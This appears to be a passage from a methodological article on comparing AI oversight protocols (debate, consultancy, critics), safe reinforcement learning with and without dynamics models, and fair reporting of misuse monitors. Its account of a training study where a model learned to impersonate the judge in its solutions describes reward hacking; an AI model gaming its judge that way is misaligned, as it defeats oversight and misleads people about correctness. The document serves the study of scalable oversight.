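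Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote up to 150 words each, simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text. Consultants, who argued alone, got up to 300 words per round, so a transcript had at most 900 words in either protocol.

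| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

For the language model, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge who read the story. For people, debate seems to have closed nearly all of the gap, but the 89% score for people who read the story comes from an earlier study with different participants. Khan and colleagues expect that people who read the story would score higher on the questions in their study, because the team kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

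Khan and colleagues also found that a language-model judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Once the judge had the quotes, arguments reduced accuracy because they helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because human judges find such transcripts more natural to read.

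This is strong evidence that most of the gain on these questions came from the quotes. Debate may still have helped, because opposing debaters chose the quotes, and each had a reason to find the passage that would hurt the other's case. Testing this would require giving a judge equally long quotes chosen by a model with no side to defend.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. If the judge is right in a share a of the cases where the consultant argues for the truth, and in a share b of the cases where it argues for the falsehood, then

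accuracy = (a + b) / 2

Suppose a judge is right 94% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 42% of the time when the consultant argues for a wrong one. If the two cases are equally common, the judge's overall accuracy is 68%. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Debate has a built-in advantage over consultancy because its judge always hears the case for the right answer.

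The equal word limit doesn't remove that advantage. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment got consultancies wrong, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier trial, in which many errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

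### What happened when the judge saw everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and the debaters had the same material, so the debaters' only advantage was that they were usually more capable models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged.

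On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

When no article was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was unaided (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. One modest gain among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. A reader who saw only the comparison with consultancy would have thought that debate worked on all these tasks.

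The researchers also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends the answer it believes. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a matching version of debate, judges noticed many more of the wrong choices but accepted fewer of the right ones. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden article, because the consultant was usually right. Judge accuracy can therefore be higher under a protocol in which the judge barely checks anything.

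### Scoring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an AI system does under a protocol by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it. Let p_F be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is

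ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

The paper's strongest example is a judge who believes whatever the system says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight. The ASD is zero because p_T and p_F are both 1, and the system would do as well by lying as by being honest. Using the ASD also avoids having to guess how often a consultant would lie.

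Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that their score, the ASD, makes the unaided judge a fair baseline even when a text is hidden from the judge. They treat that judge as a source of training labels, and the ASD measures how strongly those labels would reward the truth. This is a sensible way to choose between two training signals, but it doesn't show why one is better.

Suppose an unaided judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for an ASD of zero. If reading a few quotes raises the judge's probability for the true answer to 0.8, the ASD becomes log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, even with no debate. Debate would get the same score if its judge learned only from the quotes. The ASD therefore fixes the comparison with a trusting judge, but it doesn't correct for the advantage debate gains over a judge who hasn't seen the quotes.

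### A small test of the new score

The same three researchers tried their score on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used three language models to argue, and gave two of them a calculator in some runs. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors. As printed in their paper, that version simplifies to

ASD = 2(p_T − p_F)

ASD runs from −2 to 2. If the system argues for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the true answer is ½ + ASD/4, shown in the last column of the table.

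| Protocol | ASD | Average probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate ranked first, but it beat the unaided judge by only 3 to 5 percentage points of probability. A margin that small, from 100 easy questions and one judge, is weak evidence that debate helps. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

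The last column also shows that the squared-error version of the ASD ranks protocols in the same order as the average probability under random assignment, so it still gives the honest and the dishonest consultant equal weight, as the older experiments did. The logarithmic version can rank protocols differently. For example, a protocol with p_T = 0.9 and p_F = 0.5 scores higher than one with p_T = 0.3 and p_F = 0.1 on the squared-error version (0.8 to 0.4), but lower on the logarithmic version (0.59 to 1.10). A report that uses the ASD should therefore give both probabilities as well as the score.

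The ASD can also be positive on average but negative on a few questions, and training would still encourage lies on those few. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work look at the worst cases, since a single lie could be catastrophic.

### When a prompt stands in for a liar

Both the ASD and the older experiments depend on models prompted to lie. If a model lies badly, p_F is too low and the protocol looks safer than it is. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges of consultancy became less accurate. The same selection made judges of debates more accurate, so better liars might make consultancy worse and debate better.

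Differences in prompts can also bias a comparison of protocols. In the experiment with 100 mathematics questions, debaters and consultants both had to argue for their assigned answer regardless of the truth. But only the consultants' prompt added that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. That addition may explain part of consultancy's poor score.

A better test is to train a model on the judge's verdicts and see whether it learns to deceive. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was correct, and the model received a reward when the judge approved. In the debate version, the same model also played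 a critic, which received a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge saw the whole problem in both versions.

The baseline model learned to mislead the judge without being told to. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The baseline's accuracy peaked and then fell, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak.

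| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measured that gap from the baseline's peak. If they had started from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, as is usual for performance gap recovered (PGR), debate would have recovered 76% and the baseline 56%. Comparing PGR figures across papers therefore requires checking where each one starts.

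Comparing peaks probably understates debate's practical benefit, because someone without correct answers would probably train the baseline past its peak. However, debate needed more training steps, and it worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words, because the critic had been winning nearly every debate by writing at length.

In another run, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. It lied clumsily at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", and soon learned during training to ignore the instruction. The deception that emerged from rewards in the baseline was much more effective, which is a good reason to distrust results based only on prompted lies.

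### Adding one critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, never assign a model to lie. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argues for it. The debate version adds a critic that agrees or disagrees. The judge sees the problem and the solution in both versions, so the critic is the only difference.

The researchers used a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Adding a second consultant did not match the critic's gain on the programming problems, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain there.

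For one pair, debate's gain over the consultancy baseline fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate scored about the same with either prompt, but consultancy did better with the simpler one, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that worked poorly for consultancy.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own score at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adopting the critic's verdict would therefore have worked about as well as judging the debate, but it would provide no protection if the critic were dishonest.

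In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic's arguments to read. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates.

### Trials with human judges

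Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, talked to a language model and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking with the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Comparing their score only with the unaided judge's would make the help look very effective and miss that shortfall. Where a model is usually right, a protocol should have to beat copying as well as the unaided judge.

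Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. They did clearly better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after showing them a debate or a consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

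Using each person as their own baseline is a good way to allow for prior knowledge, but the debate group started well below chance. People who were guessing would average 50% if they guessed again, so some of the 16-point rise might have happened without a debate. A group that answered twice and heard nothing in between would have measured this. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 7 points given about 100 people in each of the five conditions.

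Two more groups saw debates before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant on its own. Accuracy rose in all three groups, so debate probably helped these judges, though by less than 16 points.

Language-model judges gave mixed results on the same topics. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

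### Baselines on both sides of a protocol

No single baseline can show why a protocol works, so experimenters can run several that give the judge different parts of what the protocol provides. The scores below are invented. They are for a debate about a text hidden from the judges, who answer correctly 80% of the time.

| What the judge gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 55% |
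| The debaters' quotes, without arguments | 75% |
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 94% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 42% |
| Both consultants' cases, without replies | 78% |
| The debate | 80% |
| The whole text | 92% |

Debate beats the unaided judge by 25 points here, but the quotes alone account for 20 of them. Debate beats random consultancy, which averages 68%, by 12 points. It beats the two one-sided cases read together by only 2 points, so the debaters' replies to each other add little. The judge who reads the whole text sets the upper limit, scoring 12 points above debate.

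Reporting the two consultancy scores separately lets readers calculate the judge's accuracy for any rate at which the consultant is right. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 42, or about 89%. Always trusting the consultant would give slightly higher accuracy, at 90%, but would miss all of the wrong answers, 42% of which this judge would catch.

The quotes-only baseline needs the most care. Experimenters should shuffle the quotes and remove any sign of which debater chose them. Even then, a debater can mislead by choosing true but unrepresentative passages. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a judge interprets it. A second version of the baseline, with equally long quotes chosen by a model that isn't arguing for either side, would show whether competition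 between debaters produces better evidence.

When nothing is hidden, experimenters can replace the quotes with the critic's verdict alone or a calculator's output. They can still create a ceiling by letting the judge read an expert's explanation of the answer. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, testing very hard science questions with and without such explanations.

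## Comparing safe controllers with and without a model of the environment

A robot or vehicle controller may lack a model of its environment, much as judges in oversight experiments often lack a text that the AI systems have read. Without a model, the controller has to learn from experience what its actions will do.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring a high reward. *Safe reinforcement learning* adds a separate cost for harmful events such as collisions. The agent must maximize its reward while keeping its average cost per attempt, or *episode*, below a limit. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel and incur a cost of 1 for each collision, with a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip on average. Delivering more parcels can't make up for exceeding that limit.

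A *dynamics model* is an environment model in the form of a rule for the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

For a car, the state s could be its position and speed, and the action a could be how hard it brakes. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) divides the true rule into a part designers know in advance and a part the controller must learn from data. Techniques differ in how much of the rule they start with.

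| What the designers supply | What the technique does with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equations | Calculates which actions are safe | Nobody has exact equations for most real machines |
| Approximate equations and a bound on their error | Prepares for the worst case within the bound | The true error is larger, or the bound is so wide that the machine barely moves |
| Recorded data | Fits a model and plans with it | The model is wrong in situations that the data do not cover |
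| No model or data | Learns from reward and cost | The agent causes accidents while it learns |

Techniques that use a model often need other knowledge too, which also counts as access to information. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), methods that learn a model safely generally start with a rough model, a set of states known to be safe and a backup controller. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that methods from control theory typically rely on knowing where the unsafe regions are.

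### A filter that overrides unsafe actions

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the machine, and works much like a shield. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common kind, the *predictive safety filter*. When the controller proposes an action, the filter uses a dynamics model to search for a sequence of actions that meets three conditions:

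- Every predicted state over the next few steps is safe.
- The motors or brakes can carry out every action.
- The sequence ends in a region where the machine can stay safe indefinitely.

The filter picks the qualifying sequence whose first action is closest to the proposed action. The machine carries out that first action, and the filter repeats the search at the next step. If the proposed action was already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

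Another kind of filter uses a *control barrier function*, a safety margin h that is positive or zero in safe states. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the margin is 10 and γ is 0.3, the predicted margin after the action must be at least 7. The margin can shrink towards zero but can't fall below it, as long as the predictions are right and the machine always has an action that satisfies the rule.

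Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 6 m/s. A car with speed v and deceleration b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). A filter that assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² therefore starts braking 36/8 = 4.5 m before the wall. If the true deceleration is only 3 m/s², the car needs 36/6 = 6 m, so it hits the wall at 3 m/s.

Engineers who aren't sure how strong the brakes are could give the filter a lower bound of 3 m/s² on deceleration. The filter would then start braking 6 m before the wall.

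| True deceleration | Filter that assumes 4 m/s² | Filter that assumes at least 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Stops 0.9 m short | Stops 2.4 m short |
| 4 m/s² | Stops at the wall | Stops 1.5 m short |
| 3 m/s² | Hits the wall at 3 m/s | Stops at the wall |
| 2 m/s² | Hits the wall at 4.2 m/s | Hits the wall at 3.5 m/s |

A record of zero crashes thus depends on the braking deceleration that the engineers supplied. If they test the filter in a simulator whose brakes deliver exactly 4 m/s², it will have a perfect record, but that record is not evidence that the filter would prevent crashes on a wet road.

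### A learner that adjusts its own penalty

*PPO-Lagrangian* needs no dynamics model. It builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps. PPO alone maximises reward. PPO-Lagrangian maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is a penalty weight that changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the agent's recent average cost, d is the limit and η is a small step size. If the limit is 25, the cost is 40 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the cost later falls to 15, λ drops by 0.10. The penalty grows only while the agent is over the limit, so the agent usually has to exceed the limit before it learns to stay within it.

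Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this learner in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In six tasks where robots run under a speed limit, its cost was 98% lower than plain PPO's and its reward was 45% lower. Its average cost exceeded the cost limit in six of 20 navigation tasks.

The limit was 25 per episode, so a robot could pass the test and still enter some hazards. A safety filter is usually designed to allow no violations. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, in which a technique guarantees that a constraint will be met, meets it with a chosen probability, or only encourages meeting it. A comparison has to hold every technique to the same level. *SB-TRPO* (2025) came closer to this by setting the limit to 0 for all the learners it tested in Safety-Gymnasium.

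### Two research communities and their benchmarks

In their review, Brunke and colleagues describe a gap between control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theorists traditionally start from a model and prove that a controller is safe under known conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers start from data, so their controllers are more adaptable but lack those proofs. Brunke and colleagues call for realistic simulated benchmarks to compare the two approaches fairly.

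Safety-Gymnasium comes from reinforcement learning research. Its library has 16 algorithms, and *SB-TRPO* used ten model-free baselines from it. Ranking those baselines is close to an equal-access comparison, but it can't show how much a dynamics model would help.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark for both communities, built by the seven researchers who wrote the review. The benchmark simulates a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified drones. At the start of each episode, the software returns the equations of motion and the constraints, which a technique may use or ignore. Experimenters can also make those equations wrong by changing a mass or a length, or add sensor noise and gusts of wind.

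Yuan and colleagues tested a predictive controller that starts from approximate equations and learns to correct them. They gave it parameters "overestimated by 150%", but before any training it performed as well as two model-free learners did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data the learners used. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the controller starting with a reasonable model.

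After training, the predictive controller and a version of PPO with a learned safety filter both rarely broke the constraints on the cart, and at about the same rate. The model's main benefit there was to reduce the data needed to reach that rate and the number of violations during training.

This test still doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method, because the model-free learners didn't use the equations. Anyone who has the equations can build a simulator from them, though it will contain the same errors. The learners could have practised in that simulator first, and only their later practice on the true system would have counted as new data.

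### What a benchmark from 2026 measures

The gap between the two communities remains. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe learners on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, but leaves model-based methods to future work. Its simulator runs on graphics processors and, in the paper's tests, handled 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium.

Each learner in CRAX practises for 500 million steps, which for the humanoid robot is 87 days of continuous movement. It is model-free in that it never sees the simulator's equations, but every step gives it a sample of their results. A control engineer with the same simulator could use those samples to fit an accurate model.

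CRAX also measures how far learners exceed the limit during training. The measure is the average excess cost, divided by the limit:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent's cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second. Its cumulative violation is 0.5. Staying under the limit in the second half does not cancel the excess in the first.

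This measure can change which learner looks best. P3O most often had the highest reward among the learners that ended within the limit, and it learned quickly. But on most of the easiest-level tasks, it had the largest cumulative violation of the four learners measured. When the humanoid had to obey a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. All four learners met that speed limit by the end of training, but three had broken it earlier.

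### What exact equations are worth

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the value of a model directly. In its simplest task, an object moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, but the controller is rewarded for moving it towards points outside that range. The object's acceleration can't exceed 1, so, like the car, it must brake in time. The table gives results for finished controllers. A return closer to zero is better, but only if the controller is also safe.

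| Controller | What it knows about the dynamics | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller | Exact equations | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO with an exact filter | Exact equations | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | No equations, learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| PPO with a simplified filter, cautious setting | Equations without the acceleration limit | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| PPO with a simplified filter, permissive setting | Equations without the acceleration limit | −187.5 | 0% |

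Using the exact equations raised return by only about 1.2 points here, and using the simplified equations was worse than using none. In the permissive setting, the simplified filter failed for the same reason as the filter that overestimated the car's brakes.

The 1.2 points do not account for safety violations during training. FAITH uses stored experience, which deliberately includes unsafe episodes, to estimate how dangerous each action is. A controller behind an exact filter can train without causing any avoidable violation. On a real machine, avoiding those violations could matter far more than the return.

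Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area. FAITH and a simplified filter both kept 99.95% of walks safe, but FAITH had a higher return (2,365 versus 2,182). A more permissive setting raised the simplified filter's return to 2,362, but about 12 of its 4,096 walks were then unsafe, compared with about 2 for FAITH.

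Part of FAITH's lead on the humanoid may come from its training procedure. FAITH's walking controller learned with its filter in place, while the simplified filter corrected a controller that was already trained. On the simpler task, FAITH lost about 10 points of return and 2.5 percentage points of safety without this joint training. A fairer test on the humanoid would train a controller together with each filter.

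### When the supplied equations are wrong

Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a safety filter without giving it equations for the environment, then compared it with an ordinary predictive safety filter. In one test, a cart had to follow a moving target while noise disturbed its commands. The cart was unsafe in 68% of steps with the ordinary filter, 23% with no filter, and 0% with the learned filter.

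The simulator used the cart's full nonlinear equations, but the ordinary filter had only a linear approximation of them. The learned filter was trained in the simulator, so its training reflected the true dynamics. The approximation may not be the only reason for the difference. With enough noise, the ordinary filter also failed on a system whose equations are linear, which Yin and colleagues attribute to how few steps it looks ahead. Testing the ordinary filter with the nonlinear equations and a longer look-ahead would help separate these causes.

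The learned filter is also only partly "model-free". It can be trained without a dynamics model, but Yin and colleagues' method of proving that it is safe requires one.

A bound on the model's error can make a large difference. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, gave a barrier filter wrong values for a cart's mass and for the mass and length of its pole. In a second test, they gave it the wrong mass for a drone and left the wind out of its model. The system learned corrections to the model as it ran. One version of the filter used the corrected model as if it were exact. The other recorded the errors in its predictions of the barrier condition and required an extra margin large enough to cover nearly all of them.

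| | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model only | 19% | 0% |
| Corrected model with an error margin | 100% | 98% |

The table shows the share of 100 runs that stayed safe throughout training. The versions differed only in the error margin, so the comparison measures its effect well. Most violations without the margin were small, which is a reason to report their severity as well as their frequency. Even having no violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Zhou and colleagues tested only one set of wrong values for each machine, so these results don't show how much error the margin could handle.

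Models learned entirely from data can be wrong too. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) fitted one to 1,500 recorded drives by a simulated car, with labels showing when it had collided. They then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. Existing filters built on this model let the car hit an obstacle. One of them compared several models' predictions and became cautious when they differed, but the predictions agreed and were all wrong.

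Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the car's camera shows next. When the errors grow, it allows for a wider range of outcomes, and in this test it steered the car away in time. It needs no advance information about the slippery area, but its access includes the 1,500 labelled drives and any collisions that happened while they were being recorded.

### Running the comparison

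Experimenters should first list what each technique receives. Besides the equations, the list should include masses and other parameter values, motor limits, the locations of hazards, any backup controller, recorded data, and time in a simulator.

They should then vary the error in the model. For the car, they could keep the filter's assumption at 4 m/s² and test true decelerations from 2 to 5 m/s², plotting crashes and impact speeds against the true value. A technique that works perfectly at 4 m/s² but fails at 3.9 is much less useful than one that gets slightly worse as the brakes weaken. They should choose the range before seeing any results, preferably from measurements of real brakes on dry and wet roads.

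The comparison also depends on when the error appears. If the brakes are weak from the start, a model-free learner trains with them and adapts, while the filter keeps using the wrong value for braking strength, which favours the learner. If the brakes weaken after training, both techniques rely on outdated information. Experimenters should test both cases, because a real car can leave the factory with an inaccurate model, and its brakes can wear out later.

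A comparison should report violations during training separately from violations afterwards. For example, a learner might crash 400 times in training and then once in 1,000 approaches, while a filter never crashes in training and then crashes twice in 1,000. The learner may be the better choice if it trains in a simulator, but the 400 crashes rule it out if it trains on real cars. A technique that trains in both needs a separate count for each.

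Data used to fit a model should count the same as data used to train a learner. If engineers made 50 test stops to measure the deceleration, those stops and any crashes during them are part of the filter's data. The learner should get the records of the same 50 stops. Plotting performance against total real driving would show whether the filter needs less data or only appears to because engineers collected its data earlier.

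The model-free learner should also get a simulator built from the filter's equations, with the same errors. If it then performs as well as the filter, the filter's advantage came from having the equations, not from how it uses them. To measure how much access to the equations helps, experimenters can run both filters and learners with no equations, approximate equations and exact equations, retuning each version. FAITH shows that a filter can work without equations, so all six combinations can be tested.

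## Reporting a comparison so that others can judge it

Readers usually can't check whether a comparison is fair without facts that only the experimenters know, such as how many configurations they tried. Experimenters can put these facts in an *access statement*, a single page that describes each technique separately. The example below covers the invented company's three monitors, using scores from earlier sections and new details that are also invented.

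| | Probe | Fine-tuned text monitor | Prompted text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in building | Activations, 2,000 labelled conversations | Text and labels of the same 2,000 | A written definition of misuse |
| Used in tuning | 500 more labelled conversations | The same 500 | Nothing |
| Used when running | Activations | Text | Text |
| Configurations tried | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Rule for choosing settings | Best accuracy on the 500 | Best accuracy on the 500 | Defaults |
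| Training runs of the final version | 1 | 1 | None |
| Test scores seen during development | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source of the score | Company's own run | Company's own run | Company's own run |
| One-off cost | $5,000 | $6,000 | $500 |
| Cost per 1,000 conversations | $0.01 | $1 | $1 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 labelled test conversations | 88% | 87% | 82% |

The statement should end by naming the question the result answers, in this case which package to deploy. The table can't show which method is better at equal access, because the probe had 20 times as many configurations as the fine-tuned text monitor.

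Without the statement, the company might announce that reading a chatbot's activations detects misuse 6 points more accurately than reading its text. The statement shows that only the probe was given labels in that comparison. The company could accurately announce that the probe scored 88% and a text monitor with the same labels scored 87%, but that 100 configurations of the probe were tried and only 5 of the monitor, so the test doesn't show which method is better. It could add that the probe costs about a hundredth as much to run, which may be a better reason to install it.

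The company should also publish how often the two monitors disagree. Suppose only the probe is right on 50 of the test conversations, and only the fine-tuned text monitor is right on 40. The probe then leads by 10 conversations, with a standard error of about √(50 + 40), or 9.5. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, even before allowing for luck in tuning and training.

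If the monitors had disagreed on only 10 conversations and the probe had been right on all of them, the lead would still be 1 point. But two equally good monitors would produce such a one-sided result only about one time in 500. Readers who see only the accuracy scores can't tell these cases apart.

The simplest solution is to publish each monitor's verdict on every test conversation, next to the correct answer. This doesn't require publishing the conversations. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that only 4% of AI studies shared their raw outcomes.

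### What existing norms ask for

Most leading machine learning conferences have a reproducibility checklist. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state how they chose their hyperparameters, what their error bars measure, how much compute they used, and whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments. The questions are about the paper as a whole, and none covers whether the baselines had the same labels or as many trials as the new method.

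Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced its checklist. NeurIPS also introduced a policy that year encouraging authors to release code, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase.

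*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at language-processing conferences. Authors reported hyperparameters and validation results more often after the conferences introduced the checklist. Neither study tested whether comparisons became fairer. Raff and colleagues found that many articles in the reproducibility literature recommend practices without evidence that they work.

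Gundersen and colleagues identify 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, many of which are missing from existing checklists. They also criticise checklists for not explaining why each item matters.

*REFORMS* (2024), by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. It asks authors to justify their baselines and to show that every input to a model is legitimate for the task. Answering the question about inputs could reveal that a technique depends on labels nobody will have in real use. But authors can justify their choice of baseline without revealing that they barely tuned it.

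Leaderboard organisers can demand more because they decide what to list. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they handle images altered to fool them, and it marks entries trained on extra data. One leading entry trained on 50 million synthetic images from a generator that had seen only the original training set. RobustBench lists this entry as using no extra data and mentions the synthetic images in a note. That label is defensible, but making and training on 50 million images takes a lot of compute, and the ranking has no column for compute.

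*Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites eight papers on unsupervised domain adaptation that don't clearly explain how they chose their settings and seven that used labels from the target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who studied the related problem of domain generalisation, recommend treating the selection rule as part of the algorithm, and an algorithm without one as incomplete. They also want authors to mark any score that used oracle selection and to limit their use of the test data. Their own oracle selection allowed one look at the test data per configuration, at the end of training.

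This advice would work well for unsupervised probes, though it covers only one kind of access.

*STREAM* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for AI developers' reports on their own models. It initially covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge and comes with a three-page template. Developers describe what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. These details help readers judge a test of one model, but a developer could follow the standard and still compare two safeguards unfairly.

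Most of these norms apply after the experiment, when authors may already have changed their question to suit the results. A *registered report* prevents this because reviewers assess the plan before anyone runs the experiment. Gundersen and colleagues note that machine learning had no registered reports until a journal on recommender systems introduced them. Other experimenters can get some of the benefit by publishing a dated access statement, complete except for the results, before the final test.

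### When the evidence is confidential

Developers can't always publish the evidence behind a safety claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

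One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

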